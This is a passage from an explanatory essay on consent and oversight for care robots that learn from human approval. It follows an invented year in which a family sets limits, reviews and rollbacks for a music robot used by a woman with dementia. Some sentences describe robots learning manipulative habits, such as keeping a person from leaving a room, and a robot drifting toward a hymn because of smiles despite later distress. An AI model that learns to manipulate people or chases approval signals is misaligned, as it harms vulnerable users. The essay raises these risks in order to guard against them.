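One proposal is that robots should never learn from young children or people who cannot consent. Developers would train the robots with consenting adults, then turn off learning before anyone else used them. Families would not have to supervise any learning, and a robot could not discover by trial and error how to keep a particular person from leaving the room. But it could still use manipulative habits learned from consenting adults on people less able to resist them.

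Critics reply that children and people with dementia would then get robots fitted to other people, much as facial analysis software already works less well for people with dementia. In Plymouth, children with special educational needs played with the robot, but Senft and colleagues excluded their data, so the results don't show whether the robot suited them.

The study of Tega's stories suggests that some children would learn less if robots could not learn from them, but there is little evidence that people with dementia benefit more from a robot that learns than from one that doesn't. Excluding people because they are old would also shut out many who can decide for themselves.

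Developers can include people in testing without rewarding a robot for winning their approval. With proper permission, developers could record people with dementia, ask those who know them well to label their expressions, and use the labels to improve the software. This doesn't teach the robot to try to make people smile, though it still uses personal data.

The case for exclusion is strong for a talking robot that has few limits and learns from approval, especially if the company pools the results. It is much weaker for a robot that learns which of 12 songs a woman likes and can delete what it has learned.

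### An imagined year with a learning robot

Ruth, an invented example, is 81 and has moderate dementia. She lives with her husband, Alan, and their niece Joan visits on Sundays. In January they get a tabletop robot that plays music and speaks a few recorded phrases. Ruth can say she wants the music, but even with help she cannot understand that the robot learns. Alan has authority to decide about her care. He asks Joan to agree to the learning too, because he benefits when Ruth is occupied. They allow the robot to learn for Ruth's own use but not to send her reactions to the manufacturer.

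They set these limits at the start:

- The robot may learn which of 12 songs to play, at what time of day, and how long to wait between them.
- It may not start a song within a minute of Ruth standing up, after eight in the evening or when visitors are present.
- It may experiment with no more than one choice in ten, and it cannot change the volume.
- It saves a copy of its policy every Sunday, and the learning ends after a year unless Alan and Joan renew it.

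Alan writes down how Ruth objects. She says "that'll do", turns her chair away or puts a tea towel over the robot. He knows she is annoyed when she drums her fingers, though she seems to be keeping time.

| Month | What happens | What the family does |
|---|---|---|
| January | The robot plays music for two weeks without learning | Alan notes how often Ruth objects, then turns the learning on |
| March | An alert shows that one hymn now makes up half the songs | Joan sees Ruth smile at the hymn and later cry for her mother, so they restore February's policy and remove the hymn |
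| June | The manufacturer offers an update that lets the robot hold conversations | They treat this as a new decision and refuse |
| August | Ruth comes home from hospital more confused | They keep the learning off for a month, then decide again |
| October | Ruth covers the robot with a tea towel on two different days | Alan puts it away each time, and when he offers it the next week with the learning off, she sings along |
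| December | Another company buys the manufacturer | They leave the learning off and let the permission expire |

Restoring February's policy in March would not have been enough, because the robot would have learned from Ruth's smiles to favour the hymn again. Her distress came too long after the hymn for the robot to connect them.

Alan and Joan also agree in January which events will suspend the learning until they give permission again. These are a new sensor or type of action, a request to share data, a new owner of the manufacturer, a move to a care home and a lasting change in Ruth's condition. If Ruth objects, Alan stops the learning that day without waiting for a review.

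They review the log together after two weeks of learning, after six weeks, and then at the end of March, June, September and December. Each review takes half an hour, and Alan spends two minutes a week checking the log in between. The reviews and checks take them just under five hours over the year.
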